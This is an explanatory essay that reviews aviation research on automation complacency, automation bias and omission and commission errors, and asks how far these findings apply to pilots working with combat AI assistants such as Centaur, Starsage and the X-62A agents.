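# Automation complacency and mode confusion in airline cockpits as evidence about combat AI assistants

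## Airline automation, combat AI assistants and the question of transfer

Aircraft automation does part of a pilot's work, such as holding a height, following a route or watching the engines. Airliners have been heavily automated since the 1980s, and researchers and accident investigators have since then studied the mistakes pilots make with automation. Pilots check a reliable system too rarely (automation complacency), accept its output instead of looking at other information (automation bias), or lose track of which setting is active (mode confusion). Air forces are now flying combat AI assistants, software that assesses an air engagement and recommends or carries out manoeuvres, target choices or shots. The job of a fighter pilot working with one looks much like an airline pilot's. Whether the jobs are similar enough for the airline evidence to apply depends first on what the two kinds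 of system do.

### The glass cockpit and the pilot as supervisor

Most of the airline evidence comes from the glass cockpit, a flight deck whose instruments are computer displays linked to automated flight and navigation systems. Lee (1989), in *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit*, listed the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 among the airliners that already had one.

A descent shows how the main systems work together. Before departure, the pilots type the route into the flight management system, a navigation computer that calculates the path, the speeds and the point where the descent should begin. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft on that path, or on a heading or height that a pilot dials in directly. The autothrottle sets engine power. If the pilots want to descend to 24,000 feet, they can have the autothrottle reduce the engines to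 idle while the autopilot holds a chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose. They then don't set the rate of descent directly. Alternatively, they can choose a rate of descent for the autopilot to hold while the autothrottle controls the speed. Each arrangement is a mode, a state of the system that determines how it behaves and what a given input does. The aircraft reaches 24,000 feet in both modes, but along different paths. The mode display, a row of short abbreviations on the main flight screen, shows the pilots which mode is active. Throughout, the alerting system compares sensor readings with set limits and sounds a tone, lights a lamp or shows a message when a reading crosses one.

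With these systems switched on, the pilots' work becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automation, watching it and stepping in when needed. A pilot who holds a height by hand has to look at the altimeter to do it. With the autopilot engaged, the altimeter still needs watching, but nothing in the task forces anyone to look. Lee, who was assistant director of Australia's air safety investigation bureau, described the pilot as having turned from a controller into a systems manager, whose main task is to spot deviations that almost never occur. People are bad at spotting such rare events. Lee's example was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that rolled upside down and fell 31,000 feet, after which US investigators concluded that over-reliance on the automation had affected the captain's performance. Lee argued from cases and other people's research, so the article is good evidence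 of what worried investigators in 1989 but weaker evidence of how often such problems occurred.

### Alerting, recommending and acting

"Automation" covers too many kinds of system for one conclusion to apply to all of them, so it helps to sort them by how much they leave to the pilot.

Alerting systems report a condition and leave the pilot to decide how to respond. Examples are the engine fire bell in an airliner and the radar warning receiver in a fighter, which sounds when a hostile radar locks on to the aircraft.

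A recommending system also specifies the response. An airliner's collision-avoidance system predicts a nearby aircraft's path and calls "climb" or "descend", and in most airliners the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. The combat counterpart is a cue to fire a missile, which an AI agent called Centaur gave to fighter pilots in 2025.

Some systems act directly, such as the airline autopilot and the military's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of a fighter and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. It can save a pilot who has passed out. According to Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*, the US Air Force fielded it in 2014. Lee described an earlier version of the idea, an "electronic cocoon" proposed by Earl Wiener, a researcher at the University of Miami and NASA. The pilot flies in any style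 inside set limits. The system warns the pilot at the edge of those limits and takes over if the pilot doesn't respond.

Each function leaves the pilot a different task and so a different way to fail. A pilot can miss an alert, or wait for one that never comes. A pilot can also follow a wrong recommendation. When the machine acts on its own, the pilot may find out what it did only after the aircraft is somewhere it shouldn't be. Evidence about one of these errors is poor evidence about another, and the combat trials so far have involved all three functions, sometimes within one engagement.

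### What combat assistants have done in flight

Helsing, a German defence company, developed Centaur. On 28 May 2025 Centaur flew a Gripen E, a single-seat fighter made by the Swedish company Saab, over the Baltic Sea, and by 3 June it had made three flights. The trials tested beyond visual range (BVR) combat, in which pilots fight with sensors and missiles before they can see each other. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, according to Helsing (2025), it had full control of the aircraft, planned its manoeuvres from the Gripen's own sensors and gave the pilot "fire commands". A safety pilot could take back control at any moment. Since the Gripen E has one seat, this was presumably the same person who received the commands. Saab described Centaur's role more mildly, stating that it "cued the pilot to fire" (*Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E*, EDR Magazine, 2025).

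On the third flight, the opponent was a real, crewed Gripen D. The team varied the starting distance, speeds and angles of approach, and in some runs cut off the data from command and control to see whether Centaur could manage without it. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that the weapons were simulated and that an airborne radar aircraft supported both sides.

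Centaur flew a real fighter through long-range engagements against a human opponent and cued simulated missile shots. The companies' announcements do not include counts of engagements won or cues mistimed. Helsing described Centaur's abilities as "human-level". One of its vice presidents, Antoine Bordes, told reporters that the agent on the third flight had about 50 years of pilot experience, gathered in a few hours, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. That figure measures practice in a simulator. *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Centaur later won several times against two former military pilots, one of them a long-serving test pilot, at a company demonstration for a German minister in September 2026. That contest also took place in a simulator, and because it pitted Centaur against pilots,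 it did not test how well a pilot works with Centaur.

The second trial tested an adviser that had no control over the aircraft. In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy let pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s talk to Starsage, a system from the American company Raft, during a joint exercise. Starsage acted as an air battle manager, the person on the ground who watches radar and intelligence feeds and tells pilots where to fly. The fullest account is Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test*. When pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's mission orders and a simulated sensor feed, then announced that enough aircraft were airborne to begin. Later, when pilots asked about threats, it gave a "picture call", a short spoken summary of where the enemy is, and reported a single group of five aircraft. A human battle manager monitored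 each scenario, and the pilots could ask for a human at any time.

Starsage does not tell a pilot where to turn or whom to attack in any of these exchanges, although the headline describes pilots taking directions. The system in Fox News's account is closer to alerting than to recommending. Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, said that it cuts decisions from minutes to seconds and that it would have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington. The article's own facts make the second claim doubtful. The helicopter's crew never heard the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner because another transmission blocked it, and a faster adviser does not by itself clear a blocked radio channel. On the first claim, Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) raised the concern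 that the same speed could displace strategic judgment.

The AI in the third trial came closest to acting alone. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In 2023 it flew a mock dogfight under AI control against a crewed F-16. In autumn 2025 the school and Lockheed Martin used it for a project called Have Remy, in which AI agents tried to evade surface-to-air missiles. When the news came out in February 2026, a Lockheed executive told reporters that the jet had reacted to the missile warning with a sound evasive manoeuvre and that "the pilot didn't have to do anything", according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

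The crew's own account, in the magazine Aerospace America, describes about six flights with at least five different agents. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, meaning individual planned runs or measurements. The crew took off by hand, picked a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew against a simulated missile until it dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft went outside its safety limits. The crew then took over again. The flights were meant to test whether behaviour that the agents had learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and the participants agreed that it did. The flights were not meant to measure how often the agents survived, and in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have saved them.

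James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled a run in which the agent needed to turn left. Instead of banking left and pulling, as a pilot would, it banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats as the jet swung into a dive. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the agents at times did things pilots would not recognise as a traditional way of evading a missile. Lockheed Martin's article presents the project as proof that people can safely monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. The flights support the claim about control, since the crew took the aircraft back after every run. Wang's left turn is harder to reconcile with the claim about understanding, especially as the crew had chosen the agent, knew a missile was coming and had pressed the button.

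Trials continued through 2026. In April, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor pod and an agent that used its live data to intercept another aircraft, an advance on using simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, written for the Air Force, describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from crossing limits set by its users. These rules closely resemble Wiener's cocoon, which he intended for pilots rather than autonomous aircraft.

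Then in November Saab disclosed that it had been flying its own agents on the Gripen E for about two years. Their tasks included assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging battle damage, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026) reports that one agent flew the aircraft by itself in beyond-visual-range scenarios. Saab intends the agents both to assist pilots in the cockpit and to fly uncrewed aircraft. Peter Nilsson, who runs the programme, said that the agents were ready for operational use but that the Swedish authorities still had to absorb them, which could take "months, or single digits of years".

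All of these trials tested the software, and the published accounts do not report how often pilots checked the agent's work, caught an error or followed a bad cue. Yet the main benefit the makers promise is to the pilot. Lockheed Martin writes that pilots who delegate complex tasks gain "bandwidth" for tactical information, and a Saab manager told TWZ that a BVR agent frees up the pilot's brain power while the pilot stays in command. That may well be true, but it also describes supervisory control. Airlines have decades of evidence on supervisory control, while far fewer experiments have measured reliance among military users.

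### When an airline finding carries over

An airline finding applies to fighter pilots only if the mechanism that produces the error and the conditions that trigger that mechanism are both present in the fighter cockpit. A Gripen pilot with Centaur engaged and an airline captain with the autopilot engaged are both watching a machine fly, but that similarity alone doesn't show whether they will make the same mistakes.

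The test can be applied to one of Lee's cases, in which a Boeing 747 gradually lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes without any of its crew noticing, although the instruments displayed the loss accurately throughout. The crew probably missed it because attention drifts away from a display that rarely shows a problem. A long quiet stretch and a system with a good record are the likely triggers. Fighter pilots' attention works the same way as anyone else's, so it can drift too. On a two-hour patrol, with a dependable assistant tracking an empty sky, both triggers are present, so the finding applies. It doesn't apply in the last minute before a missile shot, because the pilot is no longer in a quiet stretch, even though the pilot, aircraft and software are the same. The pilot might still miss a fault in that minute, perhaps from having too much to watch, but the 747 case is not evidence for or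 against that.

Whether a mechanism seems to transfer from airline cockpits to combat AI assistants depends partly on how it is described. A description as loose as "people trust machines too much" applies everywhere, while one that specifies the seats and the time of night applies only to the airliner. The best protection against choosing a description to get a preferred answer is to rely on experiments in which researchers changed one condition, such as how reliable the automation was, and saw the error rate change with it. Accident reports can seldom provide such evidence, because each accident happens only once.

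## Complacency in monitoring systems that usually work

Researchers have run experiments on automation complacency since the late 1980s, but the term is older. A 1976 coding manual by Billings and colleagues defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The manual was written for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US programme that collects incident reports from the people involved. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) quotes both this definition and a shorter one from 1981 by Earl Wiener, who described complacency as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". Wiener had noticed that the word appeared often in incident reports and accident analyses, and he urged researchers to study complacency so that countermeasures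 could be developed.

Both definitions describe a state of mind, which nobody can observe in a written report or on a computer screen. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, defines complacency by behaviour instead. A person must be monitoring an automated system and checking it less often than some standard requires. This must also have a visible effect, normally that the person misses a failure or catches it late. Most of the later argument is about the standard, because somebody has to set it.

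On this definition, a bored person need not be complacent, though boredom and complacency may go together. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a 2001 experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students three questionnaires. One measured "complacency potential" through attitudes to everyday machines such as cash dispensers, another measured proneness to boredom, and the third asked about lapses such as failing to notice signposts. Complacency potential had a correlation of 0.60 with boredom and 0.71 with lapses, so it shared about a third of its variance with boredom and half with lapses. Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports no association with boredom for the same study, so the boredom figure deserves some caution. Students with high complacency scores were worse at monitoring the automation, but they were also worse at a tracking task that they performed by hand.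 If they had only been relying on the automation, their tracking should have been at least as good as the other students'. The complacency questionnaire probably measured general inattention along with any attitude to automation.

Trust is a belief about how well a machine will perform. It grows with good experience, drops after a malfunction and then recovers if nothing else goes wrong. Pilots can check an autopilot on schedule even if they trust it completely, or fail to check a system they distrust because they are busy with another job. In the experiments, participants missed failures when they were busy and caught them when they had nothing else to do. This is the best evidence that complacency is not laziness, which would mean having attention to spare and choosing not to use it.

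### The 1993 experiments

An early attempt to produce complacency in a laboratory mostly failed. In Thackray and Touchstone's (1989) experiment, as recounted by Prinzel, people directed simulated air traffic for two hours, some with an automated aid that advised them on how to resolve possible collisions. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. Participants responded slowly to the early failure and faster to the late one, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce.

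Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that Thackray and Touchstone's task had been too simple to produce complacency. According to Prinzel, they also thought the session had been too short, but this is a poor explanation because their own experiments lasted two hours in total and produced complacency within about 20 minutes. The better explanation is that Thackray and Touchstone's participants had only one thing to watch. Incident reports that mention complacency tend to come from pilots doing several jobs at once.

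Parasuraman and colleagues ran two experiments with forty people in total, each of whom spent four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer running a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once: using a joystick to hold a drifting marker on a target, switching fuel pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right level, and watching a set of engine gauges. Only the gauge task was automated. When a gauge strayed out of range, the automation normally detected and corrected the malfunction, and the participant had to step in only when it didn't.

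The experimenters varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. For some participants it caught a constant 87.5%, for others a constant 56.25%, and for the rest it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. When reliability was constant, participants caught 33% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with 82% when it varied.

In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether the reliability was constant or variable. This result matters as much as the 33% detection rate because it shows that the failures were easy to see. People who missed two-thirds of them while flying and managing fuel would have caught them if they had been free to look.

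Prinzel reports that the group with the poor automation monitored about as badly as the group with the better automation, even though the poor automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions, in plain view, for two hours, and the better automation missed one in eight. Well-earned trust can't explain that. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the automation's consistency caused the effect and that its level of reliability hardly mattered. But another 1993 study, by May and colleagues, found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people who did all the monitoring by hand. It seems safest to say that consistent automation makes people check less, and that the evidence on how reliable it must be to have this effect is mixed.

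### Rare failures and experienced operators

Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed far more often than an airline would accept. A pilot may fly for years without seeing a particular system fail, so the failure that matters in practice is usually the first.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, early for some participants and late for others. People who also had manual tasks often missed the failure, especially when it came late. The result fits the first-failure effect, in which people handle the first failure of an apparently perfect system worse than later ones. Thackray and Touchstone's participants had shown the same pattern in their response times. After a first failure, the operator knows the system can fail and has a reason to watch for the next one. An average over dozens of laboratory failures will therefore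 tend to look better than a pilot's performance on a first failure in flight.

People don't always become more careful after a failure, though. Gawron describes a series of experiments by Riley in which participants could choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to an automated aid. Students used the aid no less after it had failed. When Riley ran a version with pilots, a third kept using it throughout the period when it was failing. These experiments measured whether people used the automation, not how often they checked it, but they count against the idea that one bad experience reliably makes people more careful.

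Most of the early participants were students, but later studies found the complacency effect in professionals too. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found it in pilots, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found it in air traffic controllers who worked with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to flag a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss it than when they worked without the software. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Their conclusion covers practice at the task, so training that exposes people to failures might still help by interrupting their run of good experience with the system.

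### Where the attention goes

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers were looking. Those who missed the conflict had looked less at the part of the screen that showed it, and other eye-tracking studies have found the same. An obvious remedy is to put the automated display where people are already looking. In the 1993 experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the joystick task was in the centre, so perhaps participants didn't look that far.

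Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Participants still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone following the marker was looking straight at them, but the effect remained. The controllers' glances were informative because people usually look at what they are attending to, but a person can look at a display without taking in what it shows.

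The participants were therefore working hard on other tasks. The tracking marker drifts off the target as soon as the hand relaxes, so neglecting it has an immediate effect, whereas most straying gauges correct themselves. A person who cannot attend fully to both will learn within minutes where attention is needed, without being self-satisfied or having a low index of suspicion.

Incident reports suggest something similar outside the laboratory. Jones and Endsley (1996), whose results Gawron reproduces, looked for errors in people's understanding of what was happening in 143 incidents that crews and controllers had reported between 1986 and 1992. The most common error was failure to monitor, and its most common cause was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation, which was counted separately. This ranking agrees with the experiments, though it may understate over-reliance,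 because the reports are voluntary and it is easier to admit to having been busy than to having assumed that all was well.

### How often should a monitor look?

If attention is limited and the automation rarely fails, checking it rarely might be the right thing to do. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people sample instruments, made this argument in several papers. Anyone who doesn't watch a system continuously will miss some failures or find them late, however sensibly they check it, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who add that calling an operator complacent means blaming that person for what may be the fault of a badly designed system.

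A simple inspection model makes the objection exact. Suppose a person checks a system every T minutes, and each check costs c in attention taken from other work. Failures arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each failure costs L for every minute that it goes undetected. Checking then costs c/T per minute. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 minutes before the next check reveals it, and undetected failures cost λLT/2 per minute. The total cost per minute is

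c/T + λLT/2

Frequent checks make c/T large, and infrequent checks make λLT/2 large. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(λL))

If c = 1, L = 50 and there is one failure every 100 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(2/0.5), or 2 minutes. If failures become 100 times rarer, one every 10,000 minutes, the best interval grows tenfold, to √(2/0.005), or 20 minutes.

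The average delay before the person notices a failure grows by the same factor, from 1 minute to 10. An investigator who knew only that a crew had missed a fault for ten minutes might well call the crew complacent, even though it had followed the best possible schedule.

But the best interval also depends on how much damage a failure does. If the rare failure also does 100 times more damage per minute, the two changes cancel and the best interval is 2 minutes again. In safety-critical systems, rare failures are often severe, because engineers work hardest to prevent the failures with the worst consequences. So Moray's argument doesn't justify being relaxed about reliable machines in general.

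The model also assumes that damage builds up steadily, but in an aircraft it often doesn't. Suppose a failure does no harm if the person catches it within D minutes, and causes a fixed loss K otherwise. Checking more often than every D minutes then gains nothing. If the interval T is longer than D, a share (T − D)/T of failures is caught too late, and the loss per minute becomes c/T + λK(T − D)/T. The best policy is to check every D minutes if λKD is greater than c, and otherwise not to check at all. As the automation becomes more reliable, the best interval stays at D until checking is no longer worthwhile.

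Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a cost model of a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They found that the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had checked it less efficiently than the model's best strategy, which looks like complacency. But their checking became more efficient over time, and it should have become less efficient if good experience had been making them complacent. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency didn't fit the data. Their result counts against steadily growing overconfidence, though it leaves open why these people checked so inefficiently at first.

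The 1993 results are also hard for Moray's side to explain. The poor automation let through 3.5 times as many malfunctions as the good automation (43.75% against 12.5%). The square-root formula implies that a person who knew this should have checked the poor automation about 1.9 times as often, and that the group with variable automation should have fallen somewhere in between. But the two constant groups did about equally badly, and the variable group did far better than either. A rational response to rare failures doesn't produce that pattern. Moray's defenders could answer that participants didn't know the failure rates, and that when a rate keeps changing, each check is worth more because it also shows how well the machine is working now. The experiment's data can't show whether this is right, because Parasuraman and colleagues recorded how many failures people caught, not how often they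 checked.

Better evidence would require an experimenter to fix the costs and the failure rate, tell participants what they are, and calculate the best checking schedule, all before the sessions begin. The experimenter would then record every check, either by tracking participants' eyes or by hiding each reading until they ask for it. Complacency would mean checking less than that schedule requires, including in sessions where nothing fails. To show that the automation caused the shortfall, the experimenter would need a comparison group doing the same job without it. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, adds that a missed signal may just have been hard to see, so the experimenter would also need to show that people who look can spot it. The 1993 experiments met this last requirement by including a gauges-only condition, but they met few of the others.

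Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated life-support system in which a fixed set of readings was enough to verify the automation's diagnosis of a fault, so they could count how many of those readings each person opened. This method avoids the need to calculate a checking schedule, but it works only for checking a specific piece of advice. It provides little evidence about how often to glance at a system that seems to be running normally.

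### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Some critics want to drop the concept of automation complacency altogether. Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, argued in several papers that much of the field's vocabulary consists of folk models, or everyday ideas presented as science. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used automation-induced complacency as their main example. They argued that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking it down into things that somebody can measure, that no observation could prove it false, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. They proposed that researchers study what people do instead of inferring uncertain states of mind.

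The criticism about labels is easy to support. SKYbrary lists seven phrases that writers have used to mean complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). None of them describes how the state arises or how it leads to a missed failure.

In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people, because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. US investigators attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. They also cited the take-off warning system, which should have alerted the crew but didn't work. Prinzel attributes the crash partly to the crew's "complacent reliance" on automation. But the unused checklist and the failed warning already explain the crash. Complacency would be a further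 cause only if the crew skipped the checklist because they were counting on the warning, and the facts Prinzel gives don't show that.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the critics by defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that these concepts are falsifiable and rest on a large body of experiments, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, supplemented by computer models. However, they did not set out to defend complacency, the critics' favourite example. A good defence of trust doesn't carry over to complacency, because people can check a system too rarely without trusting it too much.

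The experiments on complacency are a better defence of the concept, because they tested a prediction that could have failed. The prediction was that people would miss more failures when reliability was constant than when it varied, and only when they had other work to do. Modellers have also reproduced the pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulation based on networks of simple connected units. It accounts for the basic effect, the influence of variable reliability and task complexity, and the recovery that follows when the operator takes the task back for a while. The model does this without the state of mind that Billings and Wiener described. In a way this supports the critics' point, but it doesn't cast doubt on the effect itself.

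The charge that complacency is a folk model seems right about many accident reports and largely wrong about the laboratory work. Experimenters use "complacency" to mean a measured difference between groups, whereas accident investigators usually use it for a guess about what a crew was thinking, made when they already know which instrument mattered. The 2010 definition largely meets the demand for measurable parts, although it is still difficult to say how often a person ought to check.

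In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) widen their earlier criticism, objecting to the treatment of people as unreliable components that engineers must train, constrain or replace. They argue that systems work largely because people vary what they do to make up for gaps in the design. They also recall an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983: designers install automation because it does a job more reliably than a person, and then ask the person to make sure that it does. By their argument, the shift of attention towards manual work that gets called complacency is the same skill that lets pilots cope with a busy cockpit. That seems true, and it's a good reason not to blame pilots for failing to read a gauge, but it doesn't prevent the failure.

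### What the effect depends on

Of the conditions for complacency, competing work has the strongest support. Without it, people in the 1993 experiments caught nearly every failure. The other work also has to get visibly worse when neglected, as tracking does, or it would draw little attention away from monitoring, so simply being busy may not be enough. Sentries and radar operators whose only job is to watch can still lose focus after long enough, but that is a different, older problem, and relieving them of other tasks won't help with it.

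Complacency also requires the automation to behave consistently for a while. In the laboratory, about 20 minutes was enough, which is short compared with an airline flight. The participants were new to the system, so the figure doesn't show how quickly a pilot with a thousand trouble-free hours on the same equipment would stop checking at the start of a new flight. A sign that the automation's performance has changed, such as a visible failure, can make people start checking again, at least for a time.

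Complacency also requires that the operator has not recently done the task by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a scheme that temporarily returns an automated task to the operator. They tried two ways of deciding when to return it, one based on a model and the other on the operator's performance, and monitoring improved with both. The finding is useful because the scheme changes the operator's recent experience without changing the machine's reliability. The drawback is that the operator temporarily has to do the work the automation was meant to take over.

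The results with professionals and with superimposed gauges suggest that complacency doesn't require inexperience or a badly placed display. The effect of danger is harder to assess because nobody in these experiments could be hurt. A pilot who might be killed by a missed failure has more reason to look for one, but may also have more pressing things to look at. Whether a fighter cockpit meets the other conditions for complacency depends heavily on the phase of the flight.

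Finally, the automation has to fail without an alarm. In the 1993 experiments, no alarm sounded when the automation missed a malfunction, and the only sign was a gauge that stayed out of range. If an alarm had sounded each time, participants would hardly have needed to check the gauges, but they would have depended on the alarm and could have missed any malfunction it didn't cover.

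## Omission and commission errors when a machine gives advice

An alarm spares pilots from watching every gauge, but relying on it can lead to two new kinds of error. Pilots may do nothing about a real fault because the alarm stayed silent, or they may act on a false alarm. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, defines both errors in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated instruction without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka attributes both errors to automation bias.

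The "because" in the definition of an omission error implies that the person would have noticed the problem without the aid, so a researcher needs to know how often unaided people miss the same problem. A commission error requires that the person could have checked the advice against other information. A pilot who follows bad advice with no means of testing it is unlucky rather than biased. A pilot can make a commission error by never looking at the engine gauges or by looking at them and following the computer anyway, and these are different lapses.

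### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Psychologists have proposed three causes for these errors. The first is that people save mental effort by relying on an alert that is usually right instead of checking for themselves. The second is that people treat the machine as an expert and give its output more weight than a gauge reading. The third is that people share responsibility with the machine as they would with a colleague, and so work less hard. Psychologists call this social loafing when it happens among people. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

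The three explanations predict different things. If people are saving effort, showing them the contrary evidence should remove most commission errors. If they defer to the machine's authority, they should follow it even when they can see that evidence. If they are sharing responsibility, making them feel personally accountable should help, while adding a second crew member might not.

### Airline pilots in simulators

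Designers of electronic checklists hoped to prevent accidents like the Detroit crash, where the crew had not used the taxi checklist. An electronic checklist tracks skipped items, and some versions also sense the state of the aircraft and recommend what to do. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warned that these checklists might create new problems. They gave airline crews in a simulator conflicting signs of engine trouble. The electronic checklist recommended shutting down one engine, but the ordinary instruments showed that the other was in worse condition, so a crew that followed the recommendation would have to fly on the more damaged engine. With the electronic checklist, 75% of crews shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a paper one.

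Results from the crews with the paper checklist show that the situation was confusing even without a computer's advice, so the electronic checklist can account for only part of the 75%. Recordings suggest how it contributed to the errors. Crews with the electronic version discussed much less of the available information before deciding, which fits the effort explanation. The exact size of the gap deserves little weight, though, because simulator studies with full crews tend to be small, and in a group of four crews a single decision changes the result by 25 percentage points.

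In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study of 25 airline pilots, who flew one at a time in a simulator that reproduced the main displays and automation of a modern airliner. At certain points the automation failed to carry out an action, such as turning to a new heading, and gave no warning, although the displays showed the discrepancy. Pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Later a message reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, and every pilot shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire, they said that such a message would not by itself establish a fire, and that throttling the engine back would be safer than shutting it down.

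When the researchers asked the pilots to explain their decisions, 67% remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it appeared again in a 2001 study of pilots. Mosier argues that experience can work against pilots here, because they know what normally accompanies an engine fire and see what they expect to see. The interviews took place after the event, so they don't show whether the pilots believed in these signs when they shut the engine down or filled them in later. Either way, the false memory makes it harder to learn from the mistake, because a pilot who remembers checking has no reason to check more carefully next time.

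The unanimous response to the false fire is unlikely to be a fluke of the small sample. If only 85% of such pilots would shut the engine down, all 25 in a group would do so less than 2% of the time. The bigger weakness is that each pilot faced just one false alarm, about one kind of emergency. Airlines train pilots to take fire warnings very seriously, so the 100% shutdown rate is poor evidence of how they would treat a doubtful message about a fuel pump. Nobody flew the same scenarios without the automation, so some of the misses in the 55% figure might have happened anyway.

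Advice can also mislead pilots when they have time to think. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for replanning a flight around bad weather. In one version, the pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, they could also set limits, such as how much turbulence to accept, and have the computer find a route within them. A third version proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. The computer did not allow for uncertainty in the weather forecast, so some of its proposals were poor. Pilots who saw a proposal at the start explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept a poor route. It's debatable whether accepting a mediocre plan counts as a commission error, but the pilots seem to have let the computer's answer replace part of their own search.

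### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka made the missing comparison in an experiment with 80 students. Each did a simplified flying task on a personal computer for eight trials, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and press other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

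There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, out of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

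Students without the aid noticed almost all of the six events it failed to announce, so the events were easy to see. Students with the aid missed 41% of them. This is the section's best evidence that people miss events because an aid doesn't announce them. Commission errors, in which students followed the aid's wrong instructions, were even more common. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

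Yet the aided students did better overall. On ordinary events, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points (11.18 more correct out of 88). Subtracting the ordinary events from the table's totals leaves the twelve on which the aid failed. Aided students got 5.64 of those right and unaided students 11.83, a loss of about 52 points per event. One failure therefore cancelled the gain from about four successes, so the aid could improve the overall score only if it was right more than about 80% of the time, and it was right 88% of the time.

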